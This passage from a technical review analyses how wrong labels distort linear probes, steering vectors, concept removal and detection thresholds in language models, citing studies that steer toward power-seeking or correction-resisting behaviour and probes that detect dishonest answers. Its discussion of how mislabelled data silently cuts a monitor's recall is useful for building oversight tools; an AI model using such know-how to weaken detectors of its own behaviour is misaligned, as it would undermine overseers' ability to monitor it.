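The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so the more likely recorded label is always the more likely true label. A sufficiently flexible classifier trained on enough noisy labels will therefore make the best possible decisions about the true labels. For classifiers that fall short of this, Menon and colleagues show that the excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times the excess error on the recorded labels, where f_max is the highest flip rate. If f_max is 40%, the factor is 5.

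The result may fail for a restricted class of classifiers, according to a footnote in the paper, and linear probes are such a class. If complaints make up 20% of the reviews instead of half, the careless labeller still meets every condition of the theorem. But false alarms now outnumber misses because most reviews are not complaints, and the difference of means rotates by 32°.

Another result in the paper helps explain the gap. For some losses, including the zero-one loss (which counts mistakes) and the unhinged loss, training on the noisy labels is equivalent to training on correct labels with each input weighted by 1 − 2f(x). Reviews that mention a refund then count a fifth as much as the others. A flexible classifier can fit each input separately, so with enough data the weights don't change what it learns. A linear probe has to use one weight vector for all inputs, so giving some inputs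 less weight can change which vector is best.

The guarantee also holds only for a threshold of one half. If a detector should fire only when the true probability is above 0.9, the recorded probability must be above 0.9 where f(x) = 0 but only above 0.58 where f(x) = 0.4, so setting the threshold requires knowing f(x). For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't extend to balanced error, even though class-dependent noise doesn't change how balanced error ranks classifiers.

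Errors near the true boundary are a more favourable case for linear probes. Menon and colleagues model flip rates that depend on the input only through a score that ranks inputs by their true probability. The rates are highest where the true probability is about one half and fall on either side, and a further condition limits how the two classes' rates can differ. They consider this reasonable for human annotation because people make more mistakes on harder examples. They prove that under this model the recorded probabilities keep the order of the true ones, so a method that maximises AUC on enough noisy labels also maximises it on the true labels. If the true probability depends only on a linear score w·x, the recorded probability depends only on the same score.

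For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, ordinary probes also keep their direction when the errors depend only on the score and the true class. As in the earlier argument for logistic regression, the rest of the activation carries no information about the recorded label once the score is known, so logistic regression and LDA still point along Σ⁻¹Δ. The difference of means still points along Δ, because the average activation moves along Δ as the score rises, which makes Cov(h, e) a multiple of Δ.

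Errors that depend on the input can lengthen the difference of means. Suppose half of the complaints are polite, with activation 0.5u, and half are furious, with activation 1.5u, while non-complaints have zero activation. With equal classes, the correct difference of means is u. A labeller who misses 40% of the polite complaints gets 10% of all labels wrong, but the recorded difference of means rises to 1.04u because the complaints that keep their label have stronger activations on average. The same number of random misses would shorten it to 0.83u.

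All of this assumes that hard examples differ from easy ones only in how strongly they show the concept. If the network also represents politeness along a separate direction, mislabeling polite complaints as non-complaints rotates the probe's direction away from politeness.

### Experiments with realistic errors

*Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, by Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), includes an early comparison of two kinds of label noise. They trained linear probes on frozen image features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 16 images per class with half of the labels wrong. Under random noise, each wrong label was a randomly chosen other class. Under "confusion" noise, it was the wrong class that CLIP favoured most when classifying without training examples.

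| Dataset | Probe accuracy, random noise | Probe accuracy, confusion noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| Food | 42.6% | 37.7% |
| Textures | 42.3% | 37.7% |
| Human actions | 54.1% | 50.9% |

Confusion noise lowered the probes' scores by another 3 to 5 points at the same error rate. This is partly because the datasets have dozens of classes, and confusion noise concentrates the wrong labels on a few plausible classes instead of spreading them across many. With yes-or-no labels there is only one wrong answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that follow a cue within a class.

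Chen and colleagues used yes-or-no labels and errors that real annotators had made. They made three noisy versions of the human-checked hallucination labels in their benchmark, TRIVIA+, each with 15% of the labels wrong. The first has random flips. For the "dissenting worker" version, they picked annotators at random and used those people's labels wherever they differed from the final ones. For the "dissenting label" version, they picked final labels at random and replaced each with a label from an annotator who had disagreed. A fourth version uses labels from a language-model judge, which matched the human labels only 74.9% of the time.

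None of the detectors in these noise experiments is a linear probe. Two are language-model judges with a few labelled examples or an optimised prompt, and two others (a plain judge and a method that checks whether repeated answers agree) don't train on labels at all. The only one that learns weights from the labels is a fine-tuned copy of Mistral-7B, and fine-tuning changes the model's activations as well. Its results on correct test labels were:

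| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |

Chen and colleagues claim in their introduction that input-dependent noise, as opposed to random noise, significantly hinders detection, but in their results section they report no significant difference between the two in training. The F1 scores support the results section. Although accuracy fell only under the realistic errors, they chose this detector's threshold to maximise F1, so the accuracies may partly reflect the threshold chosen.

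Their experiments with noisy *test* labels are more relevant here. The plain judge had a true accuracy of 74.9%. With random flips in the test labels, its measured accuracy was 66.4%, close to the 67.4% predicted by the earlier formula for symmetric noise. It was 72.4% with the dissenting-worker version of the labels and 70.7% with the dissenting-label version. If exactly 15% of the labels were wrong each time, the judge was right on about 58% and 64% of the answers mislabelled in these two versions, compared with 78% of the randomly flipped ones. So the annotators' mistakes were concentrated on answers where the judge was also less accurate.

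Chen and colleagues suggest that these answers lie near the decision boundary, which would be fairly harmless for a linear probe. But they also think long documents made the annotators' task harder, and every detector did worse on documents longer than 5,000 characters. If annotators mostly miss hallucinations in long documents, a probe trained on their labels could turn away from whatever direction represents document length. The published accuracies aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

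Scoring against the judge's labels inflated some detectors' results. A detector made by adding three examples to the judge's prompt had a true F1 of 0.692 but scored 0.929 on the judge's labels. Optimising the prompt produced a similar gap, with a true F1 of 0.670 and a measured F1 of 0.912. The gap was much smaller for the fine-tuned model, trained on clean human labels, which had a true F1 of 0.663 and a measured F1 of 0.708. Detectors built on the judge's own prompt probably share many of its mistakes, so its labels favour them, much as the labeller's errors favoured the turned probe in the refund example.

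### Relabelling whole kinds of statement

The most direct evidence on the direction comes from Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes on activations from sixteen language models to separate true statements from all others. The others included false statements, statements about fictional places and things ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and "synthetic" statements about invented names that no model could have seen ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They then relabelled all the synthetic or all the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and measured how far the direction turned and how many predictions changed.

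They treat this as a change in the definition of truth, not as label noise. Viewed as label error, it is an extreme case of input-dependent noise, because one kind of negative is always mislabelled. The theorem about flip rates below one half therefore does not apply. Relabelling synthetic statements rotated the direction most, often by nearly 90 degrees in the word-definition data. The shares in the comparison below follow from the dataset sizes.

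| Domain | Synthetic, share of the new "true" group | Predictions changed | Fictional, share of the new "true" group | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 39% | 4.8% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Medical indications | 25% | 12.2% | 21% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 59% | 40.6% | 50% | 8.2% |

In the word-definition data, synthetic statements outnumbered true ones in the new "true" group, so a large rotation is to be expected. But the number of relabelled statements can't fully explain the effect. Relabelling synthetic statements changed fewer predictions in the city data than in the medical data, even though their share was larger in the city data. Among the word definitions, relabelling the fictional statements changed far fewer predictions than relabelling the synthetic ones, although their share was nearly as large.

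The 40.6% figure should also be read with caution. In a later version of the paper, with 21 models, relabelling synthetic word definitions changed only about 10–15% of predictions, depending on the variant, and relabelling fictional ones changed about 12%, so the gap between the two kinds of statement mostly disappeared.

Dies and colleagues used a maximum-margin probe for these results and repeated the experiment with the difference of means. In the 2025 version, the difference of means changed most in response to the fictional statements in all three domains. This is likely because fictional statements lay much further from the true ones in activation space than synthetic statements did, and Cov(h, e) grows with that distance. A probe that also adjusts for variance can fit a distant group with a small weight, because even a small weight moves that group's scores a long way. In the later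 version, however, the difference of means changed most in response to relabelled random vectors, included as a control, so distance doesn't fully explain the results.

They attribute the instability of the difference of means to the probe itself, but interpret the rotation of the maximum-margin probe as a sign of real weaknesses in how the models represent truth. The second conclusion seems too strong. The activations never changed, and any linear probe is likely to rotate when a whole group of similar examples is relabelled, even if the network separates true from false perfectly. A control that relabelled the same number of "not true" statements at random would separate the effect of which statements were relabelled from the effect of how many were.

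## Steering, concept removal and detection with a direction learned from wrong labels

A direction at an angle θ to the true concept direction can work well for steering but badly for concept removal. Steering along it moves activations cos θ times as far along the concept as steering along the true direction would, and cos θ falls slowly at small angles. Projecting it out leaves a share sin θ of the concept behind, and sin θ rises quickly. The angle may barely affect a detector, but a few wrong labels among the examples used to set its threshold may cause it to miss half of its targets.

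### Swapped contrast pairs

Researchers often compute steering vectors from contrast pairs. Each pair contains two versions of one input, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which both versions contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that matches the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. The method subtracts the activation for the non-matching answer from the activation for the matching one, then averages over all pairs to get the difference of means.

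If the labels in a pair are the wrong way round, its difference changes sign. With a random share p of the pairs swapped, the expected steering vector is

(1 − p)Δ + p(−Δ) = (1 − 2p)Δ

Each swap puts one wrong label in each group, so α = β = p and the shrinkage factor κ is 1 − 2p. Adding c times the shortened vector is the same as adding (1 − 2p)c times the original, so a researcher can undo the shrinkage by dividing the vector by 1 − 2p or by choosing a new c.

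Rescaling doesn't correct the angle, but contrast pairs help keep it small because subtracting one version from the other removes what they share. The comparison below applies the earlier angle formula to pairs in which each difference has a random part twice as long as Δ.

| Pairs swapped | Length along Δ | Angle, 800 pairs | Angle, 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4° | 16° |
| 20% | 60% | 7° | 25° |
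| 40% | 20% | 19° | 55° |

Rescaling corrects nearly all of the effect of wrong labels with 800 pairs, but leaves a substantial error in the direction with 50. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering vectors built from about 50 pairs per behaviour and scaled to length 1, with the strength set separately. Scaling to length 1 removes the factor 1 − 2p, but it doesn't reduce the wider angle between the learned direction and the correct one.

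The effect of steering doesn't change linearly with its strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified transformer in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* and tested their predictions on eleven language models. As the strength rises, most tokens become more likely and then less likely, with tokens unrelated to the concept peaking before those that belong to it. Too little steering has no visible effect, and too much ruins the text. If label errors shorten the steering vector, its effect may therefore be too weak to be useful. If the original strength was too high, the same errors could improve the output.

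The strength is best chosen on questions not used for testing. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), describes tuning on half the questions and testing on the other half, so that the choice of strength doesn't inflate the results. Some random errors in the tuning half are acceptable. If a share q of its answer keys are reversed, the average gap between the two answers' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2q at every strength, so the strength with the largest gap stays the same on average.

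The raw length of the vector is a poor guide to how much rescaling it needs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the raw difference became shorter as the number of contrast pairs grew, yet steering improved and worked at higher strengths. The angle formula suggests that this happens because part of the measured length is random error, which shrinks with more data. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 500 examples per class, flipping 40% of the labels cuts the signal from 8 to 1.6, but the measured length only falls from 9.0 to 4.4. Stretching the vector back to 9.0 would move activations by 3.3 along the concept, compared with 8 when the labels are correct.

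### Corrupted training pairs in three language models

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested these effects on three models tuned to follow instructions: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They steered each model towards six behaviours: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they computed the vector from 800 contrast pairs and tested it on another 200. They corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs and repeated each experiment three times. Their main score was the average difference in logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) between the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that doesn't.

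Steering largely held up when 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted, but could weaken dramatically beyond that. Swapped pairs significantly reduced the score for most behaviours once they made up more than 20% of the data. The swaps barely changed the cosine between the corrupted vector and the clean one, but they greatly shortened the corrupted vector's projection onto the clean one, as the algebra predicts. (The clean vector is itself an estimate from the same dataset, so this cosine leaves out any sampling error that the two vectors share.)

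The researchers chose each steering strength once, using the clean vector, and kept it for all levels of corruption. A shorter vector therefore scores worse even if it points the right way. They infer that swapped pairs would hardly affect a method that adjusts the strength. The geometry supports this, though scoring the vectors with retuned strengths would test it more directly.

Replacing pairs with strings of random characters did less damage than swapping labels, and usually changed the score little. Both groups receive the same kind of random text, so its average cancels, and replacing a share p of the pairs leaves (1 − p)Δ. At 40% corruption, 60% of the length of Δ remains, compared with 20% when the same number of pairs are swapped.

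In a separate experiment, the researchers added artificial clusters of activations to directly change the angle between the steering vector and the clean one. Scores tended to fall as the angle grew, but they varied a lot between runs, and some turned vectors steered better than the clean one. The researchers conclude that steering works within a cone of directions.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that some deviation is necessary. Its formula makes the effect of steering proportional to

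(cos θ)ⁿ (sin θ)ᵐ

where θ is the angle from an axis specific to each input. With positive exponents, a perfectly aligned vector would have no effect, and the best angle would be the one where tan² θ = m/n. But the formula assumes that the two contributions multiply, and its axis is not the average difference Δ. It is a reason to treat cos θ as an approximation, not evidence that label errors help.

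Anderson and colleagues got mostly similar results when they counted how often the model chose the matching answer or had a language model rate free-form responses, though both measures were noisier. Scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the corrupted vectors didn't seem to damage the models overall.

### Training pairs that show another behaviour

Some errors come from examples that show a different behaviour from the intended one. If Δ′ is the other behaviour's difference of means and a share p of the pairs show it, the expected vector is

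(1 − p)Δ + pΔ′

This error is systematic and rotates the direction by an amount that depends on the cosine between Δ and Δ′. The comparison below assumes that Δ and Δ′ have the same length and that there are unlimited pairs.

| Corrupted pairs | Length along Δ, 20% | Length along Δ, 40% | Angle, 20% | Angle, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | 60% | 20% | 0° | 0° |
| Similar behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 96% | 92% | 7° | 15° |
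| Unrelated behaviour (cosine 0) | 80% | 60% | 14° | 34° |
| Opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 67% | 33% | 13° | 42° |

The two non-zero cosines come from experiments by Anderson and colleagues, who mixed pairs for each behaviour with pairs for each of the other five. The mixed vectors moved towards the other behaviour's direction, as the formula predicts. Steering towards the intended behaviour weakened when the two behaviours were opposed, but changed less and sometimes improved when they were similar.

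Steering also tended to strengthen the other behaviour, although not in some tests on Mistral and OLMo. A researcher who runs the usual test, which measures only the intended behaviour, could easily miss this side effect, because 96% of the intended push remains when 20% of the pairs come from a similar behaviour.

### The Lee–Valiant robust mean

A robust mean is an average designed to limit the influence of unusual examples. Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary mean of each class with one that Lee and Valiant (2022) introduced in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It has three steps:

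1. Estimate a rough centre from part of the data, by splitting that part into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages in each dimension.
2. Discard the examples farthest from this centre.
3. Use the remaining examples to correct the centre.

Lee and Valiant designed the method for data from a single distribution that sometimes produces extreme values, not for mislabelled data. They prove that, with high probability, its error is close to √(tr Σ/n), the typical error of an ordinary mean. Even at its most lenient settings, the proof requires about 28 billion examples, because they did not try to reduce the constants. The case for using the method on 800 pairs therefore depends on experiments.

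The steering study follows the practical settings that Anderson and Phillips (2025) chose in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. They use half of the examples, in ten groups, to find the centre, then discard a share of the data equal to the expected share of bad examples.

In the steering experiments, the robust mean brought the score close to that of the clean vector with up to about 30% of pairs swapped, but not with 40%. The improvement came from restoring the vector's length, since its angle was about the same as with the ordinary mean. The robust mean worked well when the contamination was random text or pairs from opposed behaviours. It was less reliable when the contaminating pairs came from similar behaviours, because it could discard genuine examples of the intended behaviour. When power-seeking pairs contaminated the wealth-seeking data,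 the robust mean moved the vector even closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did.

An activation's distance from its group's mean is often a weak sign of a wrong label, because a mislabelled activation is a normal activation in the wrong group. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 20% of labels wrong, mislabelled examples lie about 64.3 from their group's mean and correct ones about 64.0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Discarding the farthest 20% would remove about 30% of the mislabelled examples and 17% of the correct ones. The method's success on steering data suggests that the two classes there are farther apart relative to their spread. The difference in distance between mislabelled and correct examples also shrinks as more labels are swapped, because each group's mean moves closer to the midpoint between the classes.

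The practical settings limit the correction further. Errors spread evenly across the ten groups shift all ten averages, so the rough centre has the same bias as an ordinary mean. The third step adds up the remaining examples' deviations from the centre but divides by the total number of examples, including the half used only to find the centre. With 20% of pairs swapped, even discarding every mislabelled example would raise the vector's length only from 60% to 76% of the clean length, whereas dividing the ordinary vector by 0.6 would restore the full clean length.

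Other robust means did worse. Quantum entropy scoring, which looks for examples that increase the variance in unusual directions, was the most consistent method in Anderson and Phillips's tests on roughly Gaussian data, but on the steering data it often found nothing to remove. A plain median of group averages did almost the same as the ordinary mean. Anderson and colleagues also tried taking robust means of the pair differences instead of the two classes, but this typically removed less of the corruption's effect. They suspect the activations are too far from Gaussian and have too many dimensions for the number of examples.

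With a larger dataset of 8,068 training pairs, the results varied less between runs, but corruption still weakened steering and the Lee–Valiant mean still only partly corrected it. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't change the factor 1 − 2p or the shift towards another behaviour.

Another approach is to filter the activations. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept only the autoencoder features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples. Randomly swapping labels shrinks all of these differences by the same factor, so with enough data the filter would keep the same features. But it could also keep features that reflect a cue that misled the labellers. The results were mixed even without added label errors. For coordination with other AIs, keeping 1,000 features raised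 the success rate of the difference of means from 38% to 46%, but lowered that of a linear probe from 24% to 12%. Each behaviour had only 50 test prompts, so the first change amounts to four prompts.

### Removing a concept

To remove a concept, a researcher can subtract each activation's component along the concept direction. If v is that direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

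Removing v changes the difference between the class means to Δ − (v·Δ)v, which has length ‖Δ‖ sin θ. When θ is 40°, removal leaves 64% of the separation between the classes, while steering along the same direction keeps 77% of its effect. The table below uses the worked example with 500 examples per class. Its last column shows the accuracy of the best new linear probe on correctly labelled activations after removal.

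| Labels flipped | Angle | Effect kept in steering (cos θ) | Separation left after removal (sin θ) | Accuracy of the new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27° | 89% | 45% | 96% |
| 20% | 40° | 77% | 64% | 99.5% |
| 40% | 68° | 37% | 93% | 99.99% |

Even a direction learned from clean labels fails here, because 500 examples per class are too few to estimate it precisely enough. With wrong labels, it fails almost completely.

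*LEACE* (2023) proves that removing a concept from activations prevents every linear classifier from detecting it only if the class means become exactly equal. Equivalently, every dimension of the activations must have zero covariance with the label. Marks and Tegmark conclude that, for a yes-or-no concept, a projection that achieves this by removing just one dimension must remove the difference of means.

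An accurate probe's weights are therefore the wrong vector to project out when they differ from Δ. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the LDA direction is 27° away from Δ even with perfect labels, so projecting it out leaves 45% of the separation. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe gave weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept.

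Testing the removal on the training set can hide its failure. Projecting out the measured difference of means makes the means of the two groups defined by the recorded labels exactly equal in that dataset. By the *LEACE* theorem, no linear probe trained on that dataset and those labels can then achieve a lower logistic loss than a constant guess. The true classes may still be easy to separate in new data, so the test needs new examples with correct labels.

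The LEACE method changes the activations as little as possible while making the covariance with the label zero. For a yes-or-no concept, with c = Cov(h, y) and S = Cov(h), its formula reduces to

h′ = h − c · cᵀS⁻¹(h − E[h]) / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

LEACE measures the concept with the least-squares direction, S⁻¹c, but subtracts along the difference of means, c. Multiplying c by a constant doesn't change the removal, because the constant cancels. Class-dependent label errors multiply c by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, so with unlimited data LEACE performs exactly the same removal with wrong labels as with correct ones.

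Errors that follow a cue don't cancel in this way. In the refund example, where the labeller mistook some non-complaints for complaints, the difference of means turned by 14°. Projecting it out leaves 24% of the separation between complaints and non-complaints, even with unlimited data. The remaining separation points almost directly away from the refund direction. The projection therefore creates a false association between complaints and refunds, and a later part of the network that detects refunds would respond slightly less to complaints than before.

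### Detection thresholds set on mislabelled negatives

A detector that monitors many inputs needs a low false-positive rate. A common way to set its threshold is to score examples labelled negative and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed. If some of those examples are actually positive, the threshold is too high.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 recorded negatives (2%) are hidden positives and that the probe ranks nearly every positive above every true negative. The 100 highest-scoring recorded negatives are then all hidden positives. A threshold just below their scores flags half of the hidden positives and almost no true negatives, so the measured false-positive rate is 1% but the true rate is near zero. If the hidden positives are typical of the positives that occur in use, the detector's recall will be only about 50%.

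The earlier relation between true and measured rates gives the general result. For a target rate f, the threshold satisfies

βH + (1 − β)F = f

where H is the recall and F the true false-positive rate. For a near-perfect probe, F is close to zero whenever β is larger than f, so recall is about f/β. The next comparison assumes Gaussian scores, a target of 1% and hidden positives that make up 2% of the recorded negatives.

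| Gap between the class means, in standard deviations | Recall, correct negatives | Recall, 2% hidden positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 50% |

A better probe loses more recall because it more reliably gives the highest scores to positives that were mislabelled as negatives. This loss wouldn't be apparent from its AUC, because a perfect probe still has a measured AUC of 0.99 when 2% of the examples labelled negative are actually positive. The offset correction described earlier doesn't solve this either, since it minimizes total errors rather than holding the false-positive rate fixed.

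The harm depends on how β compares with the target. For the rare concept in the earlier table, β was 0.2%, which does little harm at a target of 1% but would cut a near-perfect probe's recall to just under half at a target of 0.1%. The hallucination labels that Obeso and colleagues audited have a β of about 5% at the prevalence assumed earlier, so a 1% target would limit recall to about 18%.

These figures assume that labellers miss positives at random. If they mostly miss faint examples, the positives hidden among the negatives have lower scores and raise the threshold less. Checking the highest-scoring negatives by hand would reveal the problem in either case. In the example with 10,000 negatives, about 200 of the top 300 would turn out to be positives, and the researcher could set the threshold correctly after removing them.

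### A few clean positives against many noisy ones

For rare behaviours, a researcher may have only a handful of verified positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation in two tasks: detecting spam emails using Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negatives, and detecting Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's dishonest answers using the same model, with 340 negatives. They compared these sets with balanced sets, which had as many negatives as positives, and measured AUC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC.

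| Task | Positives | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The angle formula gives a rough explanation, although most of these probes were not differences of means. The random error depends on 1/n1 + 1/n0. With five positives, increasing the negatives from five to 1,750 cuts that sum by about half, as would doubling the number of examples in both classes from five to ten.

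The extra negatives didn't clearly help on new kinds of data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the large negative sets lowered recall by 3.1 points with 1–10 positives and by 5.9 points with 50–150. They also used a language model to write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were nearly the same.

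The study didn't test the effects of label errors, and its labels were probably cleaner than usual. For spam, the researchers kept only emails where the model's own yes-or-no judgement agreed with the label, which would have removed many disputed cases. A collection of supposedly normal behaviour might be less clean. If 2% of 1,750 negatives were hidden positives, that would be 35 examples, several times the number of verified ones. They would shorten the difference of means by only 2%, but a threshold set to flag 1% of those negatives would halve a near-perfect probe's recall.

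The angle formula also shows how many clean positives it takes to match a noisy set. Suppose there are plenty of correctly labelled negatives and a share α of n recorded positives are wrong at random. The noisy positives then give the same angle as

(1 − α)² n

clean ones. If half of 100 recorded positives are wrong, they are worth 25 clean ones. The 575 recorded positives of the rare concept in the earlier table, of which 80 are real, are worth only 11. Checking all 575 would yield 80 clean positives. Checking just 80 of them at random would yield about 11, so a researcher could discard the other 495 and get the same angle as from using all 575 unchecked.

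A few clean positives are still much more useful for detection than for steering or concept removal. In the 4,096-dimensional example, 10 clean positives with unlimited negatives give an angle of 68°, the same as 500 examples per class with 40% of the labels flipped. The AUC is 98% in both cases, but the direction is equally poor for steering and removal.

When the errors follow a cue, they turn the direction by an angle that more noisy examples can't reduce, so a large enough clean set always gives a more accurate direction. The size needed depends on the angle. If the noisy labels turn the direction by 14°, as in the balanced refund example, matching them in this 4,096-dimensional setting takes about 1,000 clean positives. If they turn it by 51°, as they did when complaints were rare, 41 are enough.

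## Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Statisticians have developed many training methods that allow for wrong labels, mostly for classifiers in general rather than for probes. Some correct the probe's threshold, and some reduce the random error in its direction. But most assume that labeling errors depend only on the true class, so they do little about the rotation that a misleading cue causes.

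### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change a loss so that its expected value on the recorded labels equals the original loss on the true labels. Let ℓ1 be the loss on an example if its label is 1, and ℓ0 the loss on the same example if its label is 0. The corrected losses are

recorded positive: ((1 − ρ0)ℓ1 − ρ1ℓ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

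recorded negative: ((1 − ρ1)ℓ0 − ρ0ℓ1) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With the flip rates used earlier (ρ1 = 0.20, ρ0 = 0.05), the two losses are 1.27ℓ1 − 0.27ℓ0 and 1.07ℓ0 − 0.07ℓ1. A true positive gets the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so on average the ℓ0 terms cancel and leave exactly ℓ1.

For least squares, the correction amounts to replacing each recorded label ỹ with

(ỹ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

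so the labels 1 and 0 become 1.27 and −0.07. Subtracting a constant from every label changes only the intercept, and dividing every label by 0.75 makes the whole weight vector a third longer. The correction therefore can't change the direction of a least-squares probe that has an unpenalised intercept, whatever the size of the dataset or the ridge penalty. It does correct the threshold, because a cut-off of one half on the corrected output corresponds to 0.425 on the uncorrected one, as derived earlier. A researcher who only wants the direction gains nothing from it.

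Logistic regression is less straightforward. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected logistic loss is still convex, which isn't true of the corrected hinge loss. But a target of 1.27 is impossible for a probability to reach. On a recorded positive with score z, the corrected loss is

log(1 + eᶻ) − 1.27z

and it falls without limit as z grows. If a hyperplane separates the recorded classes, as one nearly always can when there are more dimensions than examples, training can lower the loss forever by making the weights longer. There is no finite solution without a penalty. Ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution in that case either, but its loss levels off at zero.

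Having many examples doesn't always prevent this. Suppose 1,000 examples have a one-dimensional activation of +1 or −1 that matches their true class, and a researcher corrects for 20% symmetric flips. The corrected loss has a finite minimum if 210 of the labels happen to be wrong, but it falls without limit if only 190 are. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantees for linear classifiers assume a maximum length for the weight vector, which prevents the problem. In practice, a ridge penalty also prevents it.

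The corrected loss also makes the gradient noisier. Under the ordinary loss with correct labels, a positive example with a score of 5 pushes that score up with a strength of 0.007. Under the corrected loss, four such examples with correct labels each push up with a strength of 0.27, and a fifth with a wrong label pushes down with a strength of 1.06. The average is still 0.007, so the pushes almost cancel along the concept direction. But each push also moves the weights along the random part of its own example, and those movements don't cancel.

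Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this method backward correction and extend it to many classes. They also propose forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss on each label. If the probe gives a probability p that the concept is present, the probability of a positive recorded label is

ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)p

or 0.05 + 0.75p in the example. Training compares this number with the recorded label. Forward correction therefore fixes the misspecified link described earlier: if a logistic curve is right for the true labels, the corrected curve is right for the recorded ones. Its guarantee is weaker than that of backward correction, because it applies only to the best solution and assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities.

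In Long and Servedio's three-point example, randomly flipped labels made ordinary logistic regression wrong half the time. With unlimited data and the correct flip rates, either correction would classify every point correctly.

A simpler method from Natarajan and colleagues keeps the ordinary loss but weights recorded positives by (1 + ρ1 − ρ0)/2 and recorded negatives by (1 − ρ1 + ρ0)/2. Here the weights are 0.575 and 0.425. Recorded negatives get less weight because more of them could be mislabelled. When the flip rates are equal, both weights are one half and the weighting has no effect, so this method would not help with the three-point example.

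The original experiments provide limited evidence about how well these methods work for linear probes. Natarajan and colleagues tested the corrected logistic loss on six small public datasets with 5 to 20 features, using curved boundaries, and found it competitive with other noise-tolerant methods. They didn't compare it with uncorrected logistic regression. With 40% of the labels flipped, the corrected loss's accuracy on four of the six datasets was within 3 points of that of always choosing the more common class. Patrini and colleagues trained whole networks on images and film reviews, and found that forward correction did better than backward correction.

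### Bounded and symmetric losses

Forward correction also limits how much a single example can affect the fit. In the running example, the loss can't exceed log(1/0.20), about 1.6, on a recorded negative or log(1/0.05), about 3.0, on a recorded positive. Ordinary logistic loss has no maximum. If a true positive with a score of 5 is recorded as negative, the gradient that lowers its score has size 0.99 under ordinary logistic loss but only 0.024 under forward correction. However, the corrected loss is no longer convex, so training can stop at a poor local minimum.

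Label-noise-robust logistic regression, which Bootkrajang and Kabán introduced in 2012, uses the same curve but learns the flip rates together with the weights. The flip rates are easiest to learn when many examples are far from the boundary, because the curve visibly levels off below 1 and above 0. When the classes overlap heavily, high flip rates can produce almost the same probabilities as a short weight vector, and the data aren't enough to distinguish the two.

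Another group of losses doesn't need the flip rates at all. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, study symmetric losses, which, like the unhinged loss, always add up to a constant K over an example's two possible labels. One is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᵛ), where v is the score times the label (+1 or −1). If the researcher gives the two recorded classes equal weight, or trains on pairs to maximise AUC, the expected loss is

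loss on recorded labels = κ × loss on true labels + K(1 − κ)/2

The same straight line relates measured AUC to true AUC, so the same classifier minimises both losses for any class-dependent noise with positive κ. For logistic loss, the values at v and −v add up to 1.6 when v = 1 and 5.0 when v = 5, so wrong labels add a penalty for confident scores, which can change the best classifier.

The sigmoid loss isn't convex, unlike the unhinged loss, and neither lets the researcher recover probabilities from the scores. Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose the barrier hinge loss, which is convex but symmetric only over a limited range of scores. They report that symmetric losses did significantly better than many standard ones on corrupted labels.

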